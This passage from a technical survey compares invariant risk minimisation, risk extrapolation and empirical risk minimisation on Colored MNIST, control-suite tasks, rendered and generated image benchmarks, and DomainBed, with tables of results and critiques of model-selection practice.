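or about 28,000 with the values above. Halving the distance itself takes sixteen times as many examples. ERM approaches its own optimum at the usual rate, but that optimum still uses $Z_2$ with infinite data. A later correction repaired the proof of the IRM result without changing these conclusions.

The IRM theorem also requires the environments to differ in enough directions. This condition applies to a matrix with one row per input and one column per environment, and can hold only if there are at least as many environments as inputs. If the target is a polynomial of degree $p$ in its causes, the required number of environments grows as the number of inputs to the power $p$. The paper's experiments use two training environments, so the theorem does not explain IRM's successes in them.

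### Test errors by sample size

The experiments train the small network from the original IRM study and repeat each run ten times. The table gives test errors in per cent for ERM and then IRM.

| Training examples | Covariate shift | Confounded | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
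| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, the better method changes several times as the training sample grows. IRM is ahead by 4.4 points at 1,000 examples and ERM by 1.5 points at 60,000. Both do poorly on small samples because the colour contradicts the label in only 15% of training images but in 90% of test images. There are about 150 such images in a training sample of 1,000 and about 9,000 in one of 60,000. As their number grows, both networks learn to recognise the digit in either colour, without help from the invariance penalty.

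In the other three versions, ERM's error hardly falls, and in the confounded and anti-causal versions it stays well below the 90% that the best training rule would produce. Memorisation may explain this, since ERM trains for 100 passes through the data. A network that gave each new image the label of a random training image with the same digit group and colour would have an expected test error of 67% in the confounded and anti-causal versions and 57% in the hybrid one, close to ERM's.

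IRM needs about 10,000 examples before it pulls ahead, but the design confounds sample size with the number of passes through the data. IRM always takes 1,000 steps on batches of 512 examples, and the strong penalty starts after step 190. By then the network has made about 97 passes through the data if there are 1,000 examples, but fewer than two if there are 60,000. Krueger and colleagues found that a penalty has little effect once the network has memorised its training labels. Part of IRM's improvement with larger samples may therefore come from applying the penalty after fewer passes, rather than from having more data.

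With 60,000 examples, IRM's error is still 8 points above the digit rule's 25% in the anti-causal version and 20 points above it in the confounded one. The paper suggests that correlations due to a confounder are harder to remove and may need more samples. Since the two versions carry the same information, the extra difficulty must lie in how the network represents and learns it.

### The regression version

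The paper repeats the comparison with ten inputs, in a model close to the eight settings of Arjovsky and colleagues:

$$\begin{aligned}H&\leftarrow\mathcal N(0,\sigma_e^2), & X_1&\leftarrow\mathcal N(0,\sigma_e^2)+W_{h1}H,\\ Y&\leftarrow W_{1y}X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_e^2)+W_{hy}H, & X_2&\leftarrow W_{y2}Y+\mathcal N(0,1)+W_{h2}H.\end{aligned}$$

The training environments have $\sigma_e=0.2$ and 2. Setting some of the weights $W$ to zero removes arrows from the graph. The anti-causal version drops the confounder $H$, the confounded version drops the arrow from $Y$ to $X_2$, and the hybrid keeps everything. The score is the squared distance between the estimated weights and the ideal ones, which are $W_{1y}$ on the causes and zero on $X_2$. The table gives averages over 25 trials, first for ERM and then for IRM.

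| Examples | Covariate shift | Confounded | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 1.48 / 0.59 | 1.57 / 0.82 | 1.81 / 1.13 |
| 200 | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 / 0.051 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 / 0.035 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.58 |

In the covariate-shift version, $X_2$ is noise that depends on nothing else, so there is no shortcut to learn. This version is not strictly covariate shift, because the target's noise grows with $\sigma_e$ and only its conditional mean stays fixed. With 2,000 examples, ERM's error is half of IRM's. In the confounded version, ERM has only a small bias once data are plentiful, so IRM has little to correct.

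IRM has the lower error in the anti-causal and hybrid versions at every sample size, but its error levels off above 0.5. In theory, IRM's weights converge to the ideal ones as the tolerance shrinks, but the conditions for this are not met with two environments for ten inputs.

### A bachelor thesis that adds REx

None of these experiments includes REx. *Understanding Risk Extrapolation (REx) and when it finds Invariant Relationships* (Hofland, 2022), a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, adds V-REx to the comparison, using a regression form of the same four shifts. Hofland ran ten repetitions per setting and chose the penalty weights of both IRM and REx on the test environment.

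The thesis makes two changes that suit REx. The target's noise is the same in every environment, and a factor $e$ scales the noise in both groups of inputs instead. The true weight of each cause is 1. Training uses $e=0.2$ and 2, and the test uses $e=5$, so the test inputs always spread more widely than the training inputs. With 2,000 examples per environment, the mean squared errors of the weights are:

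| Method | Covariate shift | Confounded | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REx | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| IRM | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0073 |
| ERM | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0089 | 0.0142 |

Hofland concludes that REx needs large samples and overtakes the other methods in the more complex shifts. The evidence for the second claim is weak. In the anti-causal version, IRM's error is a sixth of REx's, and in the hybrid version, the gap between them is only about one and a half standard errors.

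The ERM row seems to contain a mistake. According to the thesis, every method trains on all environments except the test, but ERM's errors fit a model that also trained on the test environment. Under covariate shift, least squares with $n$ examples per environment has an expected squared error per weight of

$$\frac{5}{n\sum_e e^2},$$

if the target adds up five components, each with noise of variance 1. Two training environments give $5/(2{,}000\times4.04)=0.0006$, the error of IRM and REx. Adding the test environment gives $5/(2{,}000\times29.04)=0.0001$, the error in the ERM row.

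The anti-causal version supports this explanation. When both training environments have $e=0.2$, they are identical, so no method can learn from them that the effect is unreliable. In this case IRM and REx have errors of 0.93 and 0.91, close to 0.92, the value calculated from the equations for a regression on such data. The thesis reports an error of 0.013 for ERM.

An ERM model trained on the same two environments as the other models should therefore tie with them under covariate shift, as the theory predicts. In the anti-causal version, the same calculation gives the ERM model an error of about 0.11, so both invariance methods would beat it by more than the thesis reports.

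### The distance between training environments

Hofland also keeps the first training environment at $e=0.2$ and moves the second away from it, with distance measured as the difference between their values of $e$. The errors below are for 1,000 examples per environment, with IRM listed first and REx second.

| Distance | Covariate shift | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 / 0.066 | 0.925 / 0.911 | 0.917 / 0.912 |
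| 0.2 | 0.027 / 0.026 | 0.774 / 0.317 | 0.762 / 0.253 |
| 0.6 | 0.0075 / 0.0075 | 0.508 / 0.053 | 0.457 / 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.0033 / 0.0034 | 0.0094 / 0.022 | 0.014 / 0.020 |
| 1.8 | 0.0012 / 0.0012 | 0.0024 / 0.0082 | 0.014 / 0.0098 |

Greater distance between environments helps under all four sources of shift, but for different reasons. Under covariate shift, both methods follow the least-squares formula almost exactly. A wider second environment makes each example more informative about the weights, which would help ERM just as much.

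In the anti-causal version, the difference between the environments reveals that the effect is an unreliable predictor. With unlimited data any difference would be enough, but a small one gives a weak signal. The difference in risk between the environments is proportional to the difference in $e^2$, which is 0.12 at a distance of 0.2 and 3.96 at a distance of 1.8. The V-REx penalty grows with the square of the difference in risk, so for the same reliance on the effect it is about 1,100 times smaller at the shorter distance. REx performs better than IRM at small distances and worse at large ones, at least in the anti-causal version. A larger distance also brings the second environment closer to the test environment, and Hofland acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two influences.

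In the anti-causal version, adding five environments between $e=0.2$ and 2 to the original two raised REx's error from 0.0082 to 0.0120 and IRM's from 0.0024 to 0.0185. Hofland concludes that REx depends mostly on the two environments that lie furthest apart.

A theoretical result by Zheng and Teng (2026) supports the same conclusion. According to Zheng's summary in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026), a large enough shift among the training environments brings the learned model close to an invariant predictor, even with few environments. More environments help mainly because they tend to bring larger shifts. The result relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which requires the distributions to overlap, so it does not show that environments with no inputs in common would be even better.

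In a September 2026 preprint, Zheng proposes that ERM needs at least $a/E+b$ examples per environment, where $E$ is the number of environments. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a target error of 0.1, this minimum is $921/E+50$, which is about 510 examples per environment for two environments, 142 for ten, and never fewer than 50. The preprint has no experiments.

Its proof also assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits the training environments at least as well as a separate classifier for each. This assumption fails under concept shift. If red means label 1 in one environment and label 0 in another, separate classifiers make no errors, while any shared classifier that uses only the colour is wrong half the time, however many examples there are. The rule is safe only where one classifier is best in every environment, as under covariate shift.

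The companion preprint *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the gap between test risk and training risk for models trained with a complexity penalty. A stronger penalty or more data tightens one part of the bound, but neither can reduce the other part, which is proportional to the average distance between the training and test distributions. For the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, this second part alone is 1.6 times the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative even though ERM reaches a test error of 8% on the task. The bound measures how far apart the distributions are, but not whether the same classifier is right for both.

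### Two findings about covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues report that REx outperforms IRM when the training environments differ by covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* finds that neither IRM nor ERM is clearly better under covariate shift. Hofland cites both findings together. Both can be right, because they concern different pairs of methods on different tasks.

| | Covariate-shift version | Krueger and colleagues' variants |
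|---|---|---|
| Label noise | none | 25% |
| $P(Y\mid X)$ from training to test | fixed | colour reverses its meaning |
| What else differs in training | nothing | share of classes, digits or shades |
| Inputs common to the environments | all combinations | some, or none at the extreme setting |
| Methods compared | ERM and IRM | IRM and REx |

In the covariate-shift version, a network that classifies by digit shape would satisfy the objectives of ERM, IRM and REx, and only a shortage of data would prevent these methods from learning it. In Krueger and colleagues' variants, the rule that performs best on the training data still relies on colour, and the added shift weakens the IRM penalty on that rule.

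The condition of full support matters just as much. The paper on ERM and IRM illustrates it with one environment of bird photographs and another of bird sketches. If the two occupy separate regions even under an ideal representation, IRM cannot compare them and so cannot help. Full support was also missing in the pure covariate shift on which Ahmed and colleagues found that both IRMv1 and REx outperformed ERM, so the theorem about equal solutions did not apply there.

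One warning sign of spurious correlations, proposed in the same discussion, is disagreement between ERM models trained separately on each environment. On the original Colored MNIST, the two models would give nearly the same answers, since both would follow the colour. A researcher would have to compare their predicted probabilities to notice the concept shift.

Neither study tested REx on the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, but it might still help there while training is incomplete. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly when colour and label match, and misclassifies a fraction $q$ of the rest. Its risks in the two training environments are $0.1q$ and $0.2q$, so V-REx adds a penalty of $0.0025\,\beta q^2$, which pushes $q$ towards zero. Mismatched images make up 90% of the test set, so $q$ largely determines the test error. The advantage would disappear once the network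 fitted all its training images, because both risks would then be zero.

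## Simulated control tasks and rendered images

The designer of a digit benchmark fixes the mix of inputs before training starts, but in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the agent's behaviour determines much of that mix. Krueger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether REx keeps its advantage over IRM outside image classification. With rendered and generated images, some of which look almost like photographs, the designer controls the mix, as with the digits.

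### A state and its scaled copy

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated bodies for an agent to move. In walker_walk a two-legged figure has to walk, in finger_spin a finger has to keep a hinged object spinning, and in cartpole_swingup a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. The simulator describes the body at each moment by a state vector $s$. Krueger and colleagues hide this vector and give the agent the observation

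$$o=(s+\varepsilon,\ \eta s').$$

Here $s'$ is an exact copy of one or two coordinates of the state, and $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,0.01)$ is noise on those coordinates of the original. The scaling factor $\eta$ is 1 and 2 in the two training environments and 3 in the test. The copy is more precise than the noisy reading, but its relation to the state changes with $\eta$, so it has the same role as colour in Colored MNIST.

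The agent uses Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. Both training environments share a representation of the observation. This representation is trained through the critic and through an auxiliary network that predicts the next three rewards, given the next three actions.

The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, affects the inputs throughout training. An untrained walker falls over and mostly sees states in which it is on the ground, while a trained one mostly sees states in which it is walking. The agent learns from a store of up to a million past steps, which mixes old behaviour with new. If the agent relies on the copy, it may act differently at $\eta=1$ and $\eta=2$ in the same physical state, and so visit different states in the two environments. At $\eta=3$, an inflated reading can cause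 a bad action, which leads to an unfamiliar state and another bad action. Krueger and colleagues attribute the covariate shift in these tasks to randomness in the environment and the policy.

As the agent improves, the critic's target for the same state also changes, because the critic estimates future reward, which depends on the agent's later actions. The reward predictor's target is largely unaffected, because the simulator's physics determines the rewards once the actions are given.

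### REx on walker_walk and finger_spin

REx outperforms both IRM and ERM in the test environments of walker_walk and finger_spin. Krueger and colleagues report learning curves over 10 random seeds, with bands of one standard error, but no final scores. They tuned the penalties on cartpole_swingup, trying four weights from 0.01 to 10 and three points in training at which to raise them. They chose a weight of 1, raised after 10,000 iterations, and then evaluated once on each of the other two tasks. This is fairer than the tuning for the Colored MNIST scores, which used test labels from the same task.

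It is less clear why REx wins. Suppose the target is a single state coordinate with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01, and the predictor is linear, with weight $a$ on the noisy reading and $b$ on the copy. Its squared error is then

$$(a+b\eta-1)^2+0.01\,a^2 .$$

The table gives the error in thousandths, using the limit of a large penalty for V-REx and IRMv1.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ | $\eta=3$ (test) |
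|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.909 | 0.055 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| V-REx | 0.917 | 0.055 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| IRMv1 | 0.990 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

In this simplified version, IRMv1 does best in the test and V-REx does worst, the opposite of what Krueger and colleagues observed. As in their theorem on recovering causes, the error is quadratic in $\eta$, so a predictor that uses the copy can have equal errors at two values of $\eta$.

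A neural network has a much better shortcut, because it can infer $\eta$ from the ratio of the two readings. If the copy reads 1, the state is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, a difference of five standard deviations of the noise. A network that recognises the environment can divide the copy by the right factor and recover the state almost exactly. Its risks would be close to zero, so neither penalty would add much to its loss. In the test the ratio is 3, which appears in training only when the state is close to zero and noise hides the true ratio.

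The shade variant of Colored MNIST had the same problem, since its training environments shared no inputs. REx's success on the control tasks must therefore come partly from the way training proceeds or from the shifts that the policy causes. A comparison with $\eta$ held at 1 throughout would show how much REx gains from handling the policy's shifts alone.

### Shape and colour as a joint distribution

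With rendered images, a designer can set the frequency of every combination of features. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each image $x$ by attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, such as shape, colour and position, one of which is the label. The joint distribution factors into

$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\,p(x\mid y^{1:K}).$$

The first factor gives the frequency of each combination of attributes, and the second describes what images with those attributes look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor changes between training and test. In their test data, every combination is equally common. They study three departures from this in training:

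- *Spurious correlation*: two attributes depend on each other in training but not in the test.
- *Low-data drift*: some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in the test.
- *Unseen data shift*: some values never occur in training, although at least two others do.

Their running example is dSprites, a set of images of hearts, ellipses and squares, to which they add the colours red, green and blue. The task is to name the shape. The next table gives illustrative counts, in the order red, green, blue, for how 900 training images might be divided under each shift.

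| Shape | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data shift | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 280 / 10 / 10 | 135 / 135 / 30 | 150 / 150 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Ellipse | 10 / 280 / 10 | 135 / 135 / 30 | 150 / 150 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Square | 10 / 10 / 280 | 135 / 135 / 30 | 150 / 150 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Under spurious correlation, a red image is a heart with probability $280/300=0.93$, and a rule that predicts shape from colour is right on 93% of training images and 33% of test images. In the other two columns, colour does not predict shape, so there is no shortcut to learn. The risk there is that the network fails to recognise a blue heart. If it guesses on blue images and is right on all others, it scores 78% on the test set.

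Every image shows its shape, just as the clear photographs show a cow or a camel, so all three cases, including the spurious correlation, are pure covariate shift. This no longer holds exactly in the experiments that Wiles and colleagues run with random label errors.

Because the designer knows both distributions, they can calculate the right correction. Wiles and colleagues weight each combination by its test frequency divided by its training frequency. In the spurious column, a red heart gets weight $100/280=0.36$ and a blue heart gets weight 10. After reweighting, colour and shape are independent. In the unseen column, the weight for blue would require dividing by zero, so reweighting cannot help.

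### Nineteen methods and 85,000 models

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D (rendered objects in a room), MPI3D (objects on a robot arm), SmallNORB (toys under varied lighting), Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife camera images). They group MPI3D with the synthetic datasets, although it consists of real photographs.

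The methods include five network architectures and five domain generalisation methods (IRM, DeepCORAL, DANN, SagNet and domain MixUp), but not REx. They also include ready-made augmentations, which crop or recolour training images, and a learned augmentation based on CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another.

| Shift | Best on average | Other methods that help |
|---|---|---|
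| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN augmentation | Pretraining on ImageNet, standard ImageNet augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain generalisation methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other ready-made augmentations |

Domain generalisation methods give limited gains and are rarely much better than ready-made augmentation. The most consistent of them is DANN, which trains the representation so that a second network cannot identify the domain from it.

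IRM's weak results are unsurprising because Wiles and colleagues treat each value of the second attribute as a domain. In the dSprites example, all red images are one environment and all green images are another. A representation that includes colour shares no values between environments, so IRM's constraint doesn't rule it out. DANN, by contrast, penalises any colour information in the representation. Under low-data drift and unseen data shift, colour and shape are independent in the training data, so this penalty does no harm, and DANN helps most in these settings.

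Two design choices also make it hard for IRM to improve on the baseline. The baseline's training already oversamples rare combinations, so it is stronger than plain ERM. In the dSprites example, a blue heart would count 28 times as much as a red one. Wiles and colleagues also tried only IRM penalties from 0.01 to 10, while the random search on Colored MNIST started at 100.

Learned augmentation addresses the shift more directly by using a translation network to give each training image a random colour without changing its label. This brings the distribution in the table's spurious column close to the one in the test column. The method requires the attribute of every training image, and the network cannot produce colours absent from its training data, which may be why the gains are smaller under unseen data shift.

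Under unseen data shift, pretraining does best on the four simpler datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer (ViT) or a plain fully connected network on iWildCam. Random colour changes are essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17. An augmentation helps when it varies something irrelevant to the label, and the colour of stained tissue may well be relevant.

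The choice of label matters at least as much. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label in dSprites and withheld some shapes from training, all the methods reached nearly perfect accuracy on the unseen shapes. The images were the same, but colour is easier to learn than shape. An "unseen value" score therefore partly measures how hard the label is to learn compared with the attribute that shifts.

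Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, find similar disagreement between benchmarks, with the best methods on one performing poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. To follow this advice, practitioners need to know something about the shift they will face, and Wiles and colleagues say that shift is hard to pinpoint in a given application.

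### Dogs on the wrong background

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of control to realistic images in *Spawrious*. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They wrote the prompts by filling in a template with the breed, fur colour, pose, location and time of day. Stable Diffusion sometimes left the dog out, so they ran a captioning model on every image and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

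In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in most training images and shares a generic background with the other breeds in the rest. The breed's own background makes up 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. In the test, each breed appears only on a background that it never had in training. In the easy version these are the other breeds' own backgrounds:

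| Breed | Own background in training | Generic background | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | desert | beach | dirt |
| Dachshund | jungle | beach | snow |
| Labrador | dirt | beach | desert |
| Corgi | snow | beach | jungle |

IRM cannot use the change from 97% to 87% to identify the background as spurious, although Lynch and colleagues expect such methods to do so. In both environments, a dog in the desert is always a bulldog, and a dog on the beach is equally likely to be any of the four breeds. The frequency of each background changes between environments, but its relation to breed does not, so the background meets the definition of an invariant feature in the training data.

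REx would penalise a rule that uses only the background, because its risk differs between environments. If the rule guesses on beach images, it misclassifies 2.25% of images in one environment and 9.75% in the other. But a network can avoid this penalty by using the background everywhere except on the beach and recognising the dog there. This network makes no training errors in either environment, yet misclassifies every test image in the easy version. It scores as well under ERM, group DRO, IRM and REx as a network that recognises the dog everywhere. The label is visible in every image, so this is covariate shift with missing support, as in Ahmed and colleagues' test with rearranged colours.

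The many-to-many versions link pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. In the easy version, the first training environment shows bulldogs on dirt and dachshunds in the jungle, and the second swaps their backgrounds. Labradors and corgis are swapped between snow and beach in the same way. The test moves each pair of breeds to the other pair's backgrounds. Comparing the training environments reveals that dirt doesn't identify a bulldog, but in both environments a dog on dirt is always a bulldog or a dachshund. A network that uses the background to pick the pair, and the dog's appearance to pick the breed within it, makes no training errors but misclassifies every test image. In the hard version, the two training environments share no backgrounds.

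Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned two networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with ResNet18 first. CORAL, which Wiles and colleagues call DeepCORAL, penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the learned features.

| Version | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
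|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2 / 77.5 | 68.7 / 80.6 | 71.3 / 75.5 | 83.9 / 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9 / 76.6 | 71.9 / 76.0 | 68.2 / 76.4 | 74.0 / 81.1 |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7 / 71.3 | 60.9 / 77.0 | 63.8 / 74.9 | 72.2 / 79.7 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5 / 83.8 | 74.8 / 80.0 | 73.3 / 76.2 | 79.9 / 81.3 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4 / 53.1 | 52.1 / 61.0 | 42.4 / 67.8 | 58.1 / 65.2 |
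| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0 / 58.7 | 52.8 / 60.9 | 44.5 / 60.9 | 56.5 / 68.0 |
| Average | 63.1 / 70.2 | 63.5 / 72.6 | 60.6 / 71.9 | 70.8 / 77.5 |

All methods reach 98 to 99% on new images from the training distribution, so only the shifted test shows these gaps. Lynch and colleagues leave the evaluation of REx to future work. The analysis above gives little reason to expect REx to do much better than ERM once a network fits the training images.

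With the smaller network, IRM has the lowest average, which Lynch and colleagues take as confirming earlier warnings about it. With the larger network, it beats ERM by 1.8 points on average, but only because of the medium many-to-many version. On the other five, ERM averages 73.6% and IRM 72.8%. On that same medium version, IRM trails ERM by 9 points with the smaller network. These results are too unstable to support a general conclusion for or against IRM.

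CORAL's lead in the one-to-one versions has a simpler explanation. The share of generic backgrounds rises from 3% to 13% between the two training environments, while the breeds are equally common in both. Features that encode the background therefore have different averages in the two environments, so matching the averages discourages the model from using them. It does not discourage features that encode the breed, because their averages already match.

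The difficulty levels also depend on ERM, because Lynch and colleagues searched over random pairings of breeds and backgrounds and chose the easy, medium and hard versions by how well a standard ERM classifier performed on them. They give no theoretical reason for the differences in difficulty. If a version is hard because ERM happened to do badly on it, any method whose errors differ from ERM's will look better than it is.

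### What the generator leaves uncontrolled

Spawrious has fur, shadows, weather and varied poses, which dSprites lacks, so a good score on it is better evidence that a method can cope with complicated images. However, Lynch and colleagues control only the text of the prompt. When a renderer places a red heart in a scene, the picture is certain to contain one, whereas a text-to-image model may draw the wrong breed of dog. A caption that only mentions a dog would not reveal the mistake. The rate of such label errors is therefore also unknown, and it could vary with the background.

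Generator artefacts are harder to notice. The breed name is part of the prompt, so it can influence the whole picture, including the framing, lighting and ground texture. If the generator tends to show corgis closer to the camera, for example, distance predicts the label. The same generator produces the training and test images, so this cue would work equally well in both. The IRM and REx objectives would not penalise it, and test accuracy would overstate how well the network recognises dogs. The filter could add a similar bias, since it keeps only pictures in which a captioning model detects the dog.

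In the easy one-to-one version, the prompts for all four breeds include the same generic background, a beach. A researcher could check for artefacts by cutting the dogs out of the beach images and training a classifier on what remains. An accuracy above 25% would mean that the surroundings, or the outline of the cut, reveal the breed. Testing on real photographs of the four breeds would show how much the artefacts matter in practice, though the photographs would also differ from the generated images in other ways.

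Pretraining weakens the designer's control further. Even if the dSprites training images contain no blue hearts, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many blue objects. ImageNet also contains many breeds of dog in many places, so some of the accuracy on Spawrious may come from photographs outside the benchmark. This helps the network's user, but the designer can exclude combinations only from the last stage of training.

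Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are pretrained on vast and varied data with an objective that involves no task-specific label, so nobody sets the frequency of a spurious pairing in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) therefore measures the effect of spurious features on such models directly, as the loss of accuracy when the features are present. It also proposes using a wide range of these features to test whether a model can learn to ignore spurious features in general, including new ones.

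This kind of test can show that a model relies on a spurious feature, but not which kind of shift is responsible. A researcher can count the blue hearts in a dSprites training set, but usually cannot tell whether a combination was rare, absent, or common but misleadingly labelled when a model was trained on much of the web. Ordinary pretraining data also lack the environments that IRM and REx need.

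## Model selection and transfer to natural data

Some natural datasets are already divided into environments, such as hospitals, cameras or years, but they rarely include labelled examples from the environment where the model will be used. Researchers still need validation data for *model selection*, which includes choosing a learning rate, a penalty weight and when to stop training. In work on synthetic benchmarks, they have often taken this data from the test environment.

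### Three sources of validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that every selection rule assumes something about how the test environment relates to the training environments. They therefore regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete. They compare three rules:

- *Pooled training environments.* The researcher sets aside part of every training environment and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on those parts combined. This assumes that the test examples resemble the training examples.
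- *Held-out training environment.* The researcher trains several models with the same settings, leaving out a different training environment each time, and averages their accuracies on the environments left out. The best settings then get a final run on all the training environments. This assumes that training and test environments come from one wider population of environments.
- *Test environment.* The researcher keeps the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark. When they use it, they look only at the last checkpoint of each run, to limit how much the test labels can help.

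Any of these rules can reverse a ranking. On Colored MNIST, a network that follows colour has 85% accuracy on the pooled validation data, while one that follows the digit has 75%. If a search over IRM's settings produces a network that ignores colour, selecting by pooled validation accuracy will discard it.

Holding out a training environment gives the same two scores, because the colour rule gets 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. It also prevents the researcher from tuning V-REx's penalty weight $\beta$. With two training environments, holding one out leaves a single risk, whose variance is zero, so the penalty has no effect for any $\beta$.

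Validation on the test environment tends to select models that rely on the digit, but it also favours methods whose results vary a lot. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy over 20 random settings, but standard deviations of 1 and 5 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best of 20 lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the more variable method's best result is about 7.5 points higher. That model may be as good as its score, but nobody could identify it without test labels.

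### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

The original Colored MNIST scores came from settings chosen partly by test accuracy, and Krueger and colleagues reused those settings for REx. In their main table, they strike through the results obtained by tuning on the test set. They also call access to the test environment inappropriate, since the aim is to find methods that work on unknown distributions.

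To avoid leaking test information from PACS, Krueger and colleagues chose their settings using test accuracies on VLCS, then applied them to PACS unchanged, as described in an appendix. Both are image collections with four environments. The VLCS environments are four sources of photographs, and the PACS environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each environment serves as the test in turn, so looking at any PACS result before choosing the settings would leak test information.

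On VLCS, REx averages 73.3% accuracy and ERM 71.6%. On PACS, REx leads by only 0.5 points, and most of that lead comes from the sketches. Part of the lead on VLCS may come from testing more hyperparameter settings for REx. The search covered two batch sizes, two learning rates and six penalty weights, so if Krueger and colleagues tried every combination, they selected the REx result from 24 settings and the result for ERM, which has no penalty weight, from four.

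### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. It contains fourteen algorithms, including ERM, IRM, V-REx and group DRO, and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are synthetic, and the environments in Rotated MNIST differ in the angle of the digits. The other five are VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in several styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles).

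Each environment serves once as the test environment. For each algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeat the whole study three times, which requires training 58,000 models. The table gives average percentage accuracies over the seven datasets.

| Validation data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
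| Pooled training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Held-out training environment | 63.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 65.0 |
| Test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but in their table CORAL beats it by 1.8 points under the held-out rule. They also report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant. Many of the algorithms behave almost like ERM when a penalty weight is close to zero, which helps explain why the averages are so similar.

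IRM and V-REx fall behind ERM under pooled validation almost entirely because of DomainNet, where both score about 34% and ERM scores 41%. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.9%, V-REx 71.0% and IRM 70.6%. The drawings in DomainNet are much harder to classify than its photographs, so equal risks may be the wrong target there. This would explain V-REx's low score but not IRM's, which is just as low.

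IRM scores below ERM on all five natural datasets even when the researcher selects models using test labels, so the selection rule does not explain its poor performance on natural images. V-REx scores half a point above ERM on VLCS and PACS and below it on the other three. Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that one function of the image is optimal in every environment of such datasets, in which case an invariance penalty would have little to correct.

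### What the Colored MNIST average hides

DomainBed's results change between versions. Krueger and colleagues took their figures for ERM and IRM from an earlier version and added V-REx. On Colored MNIST, they reported 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. The corresponding figures in the published version are 51.5%, 52.0% and 51.8%, which changes the ranking of the three methods.

All these averages look like guessing between two classes, but none of the environments gives a score near 50%. With pooled validation, the published accuracies are:

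| Method | Colour matches 90% (test) | Colour matches 80% (test) | Colour matches 10% (test) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
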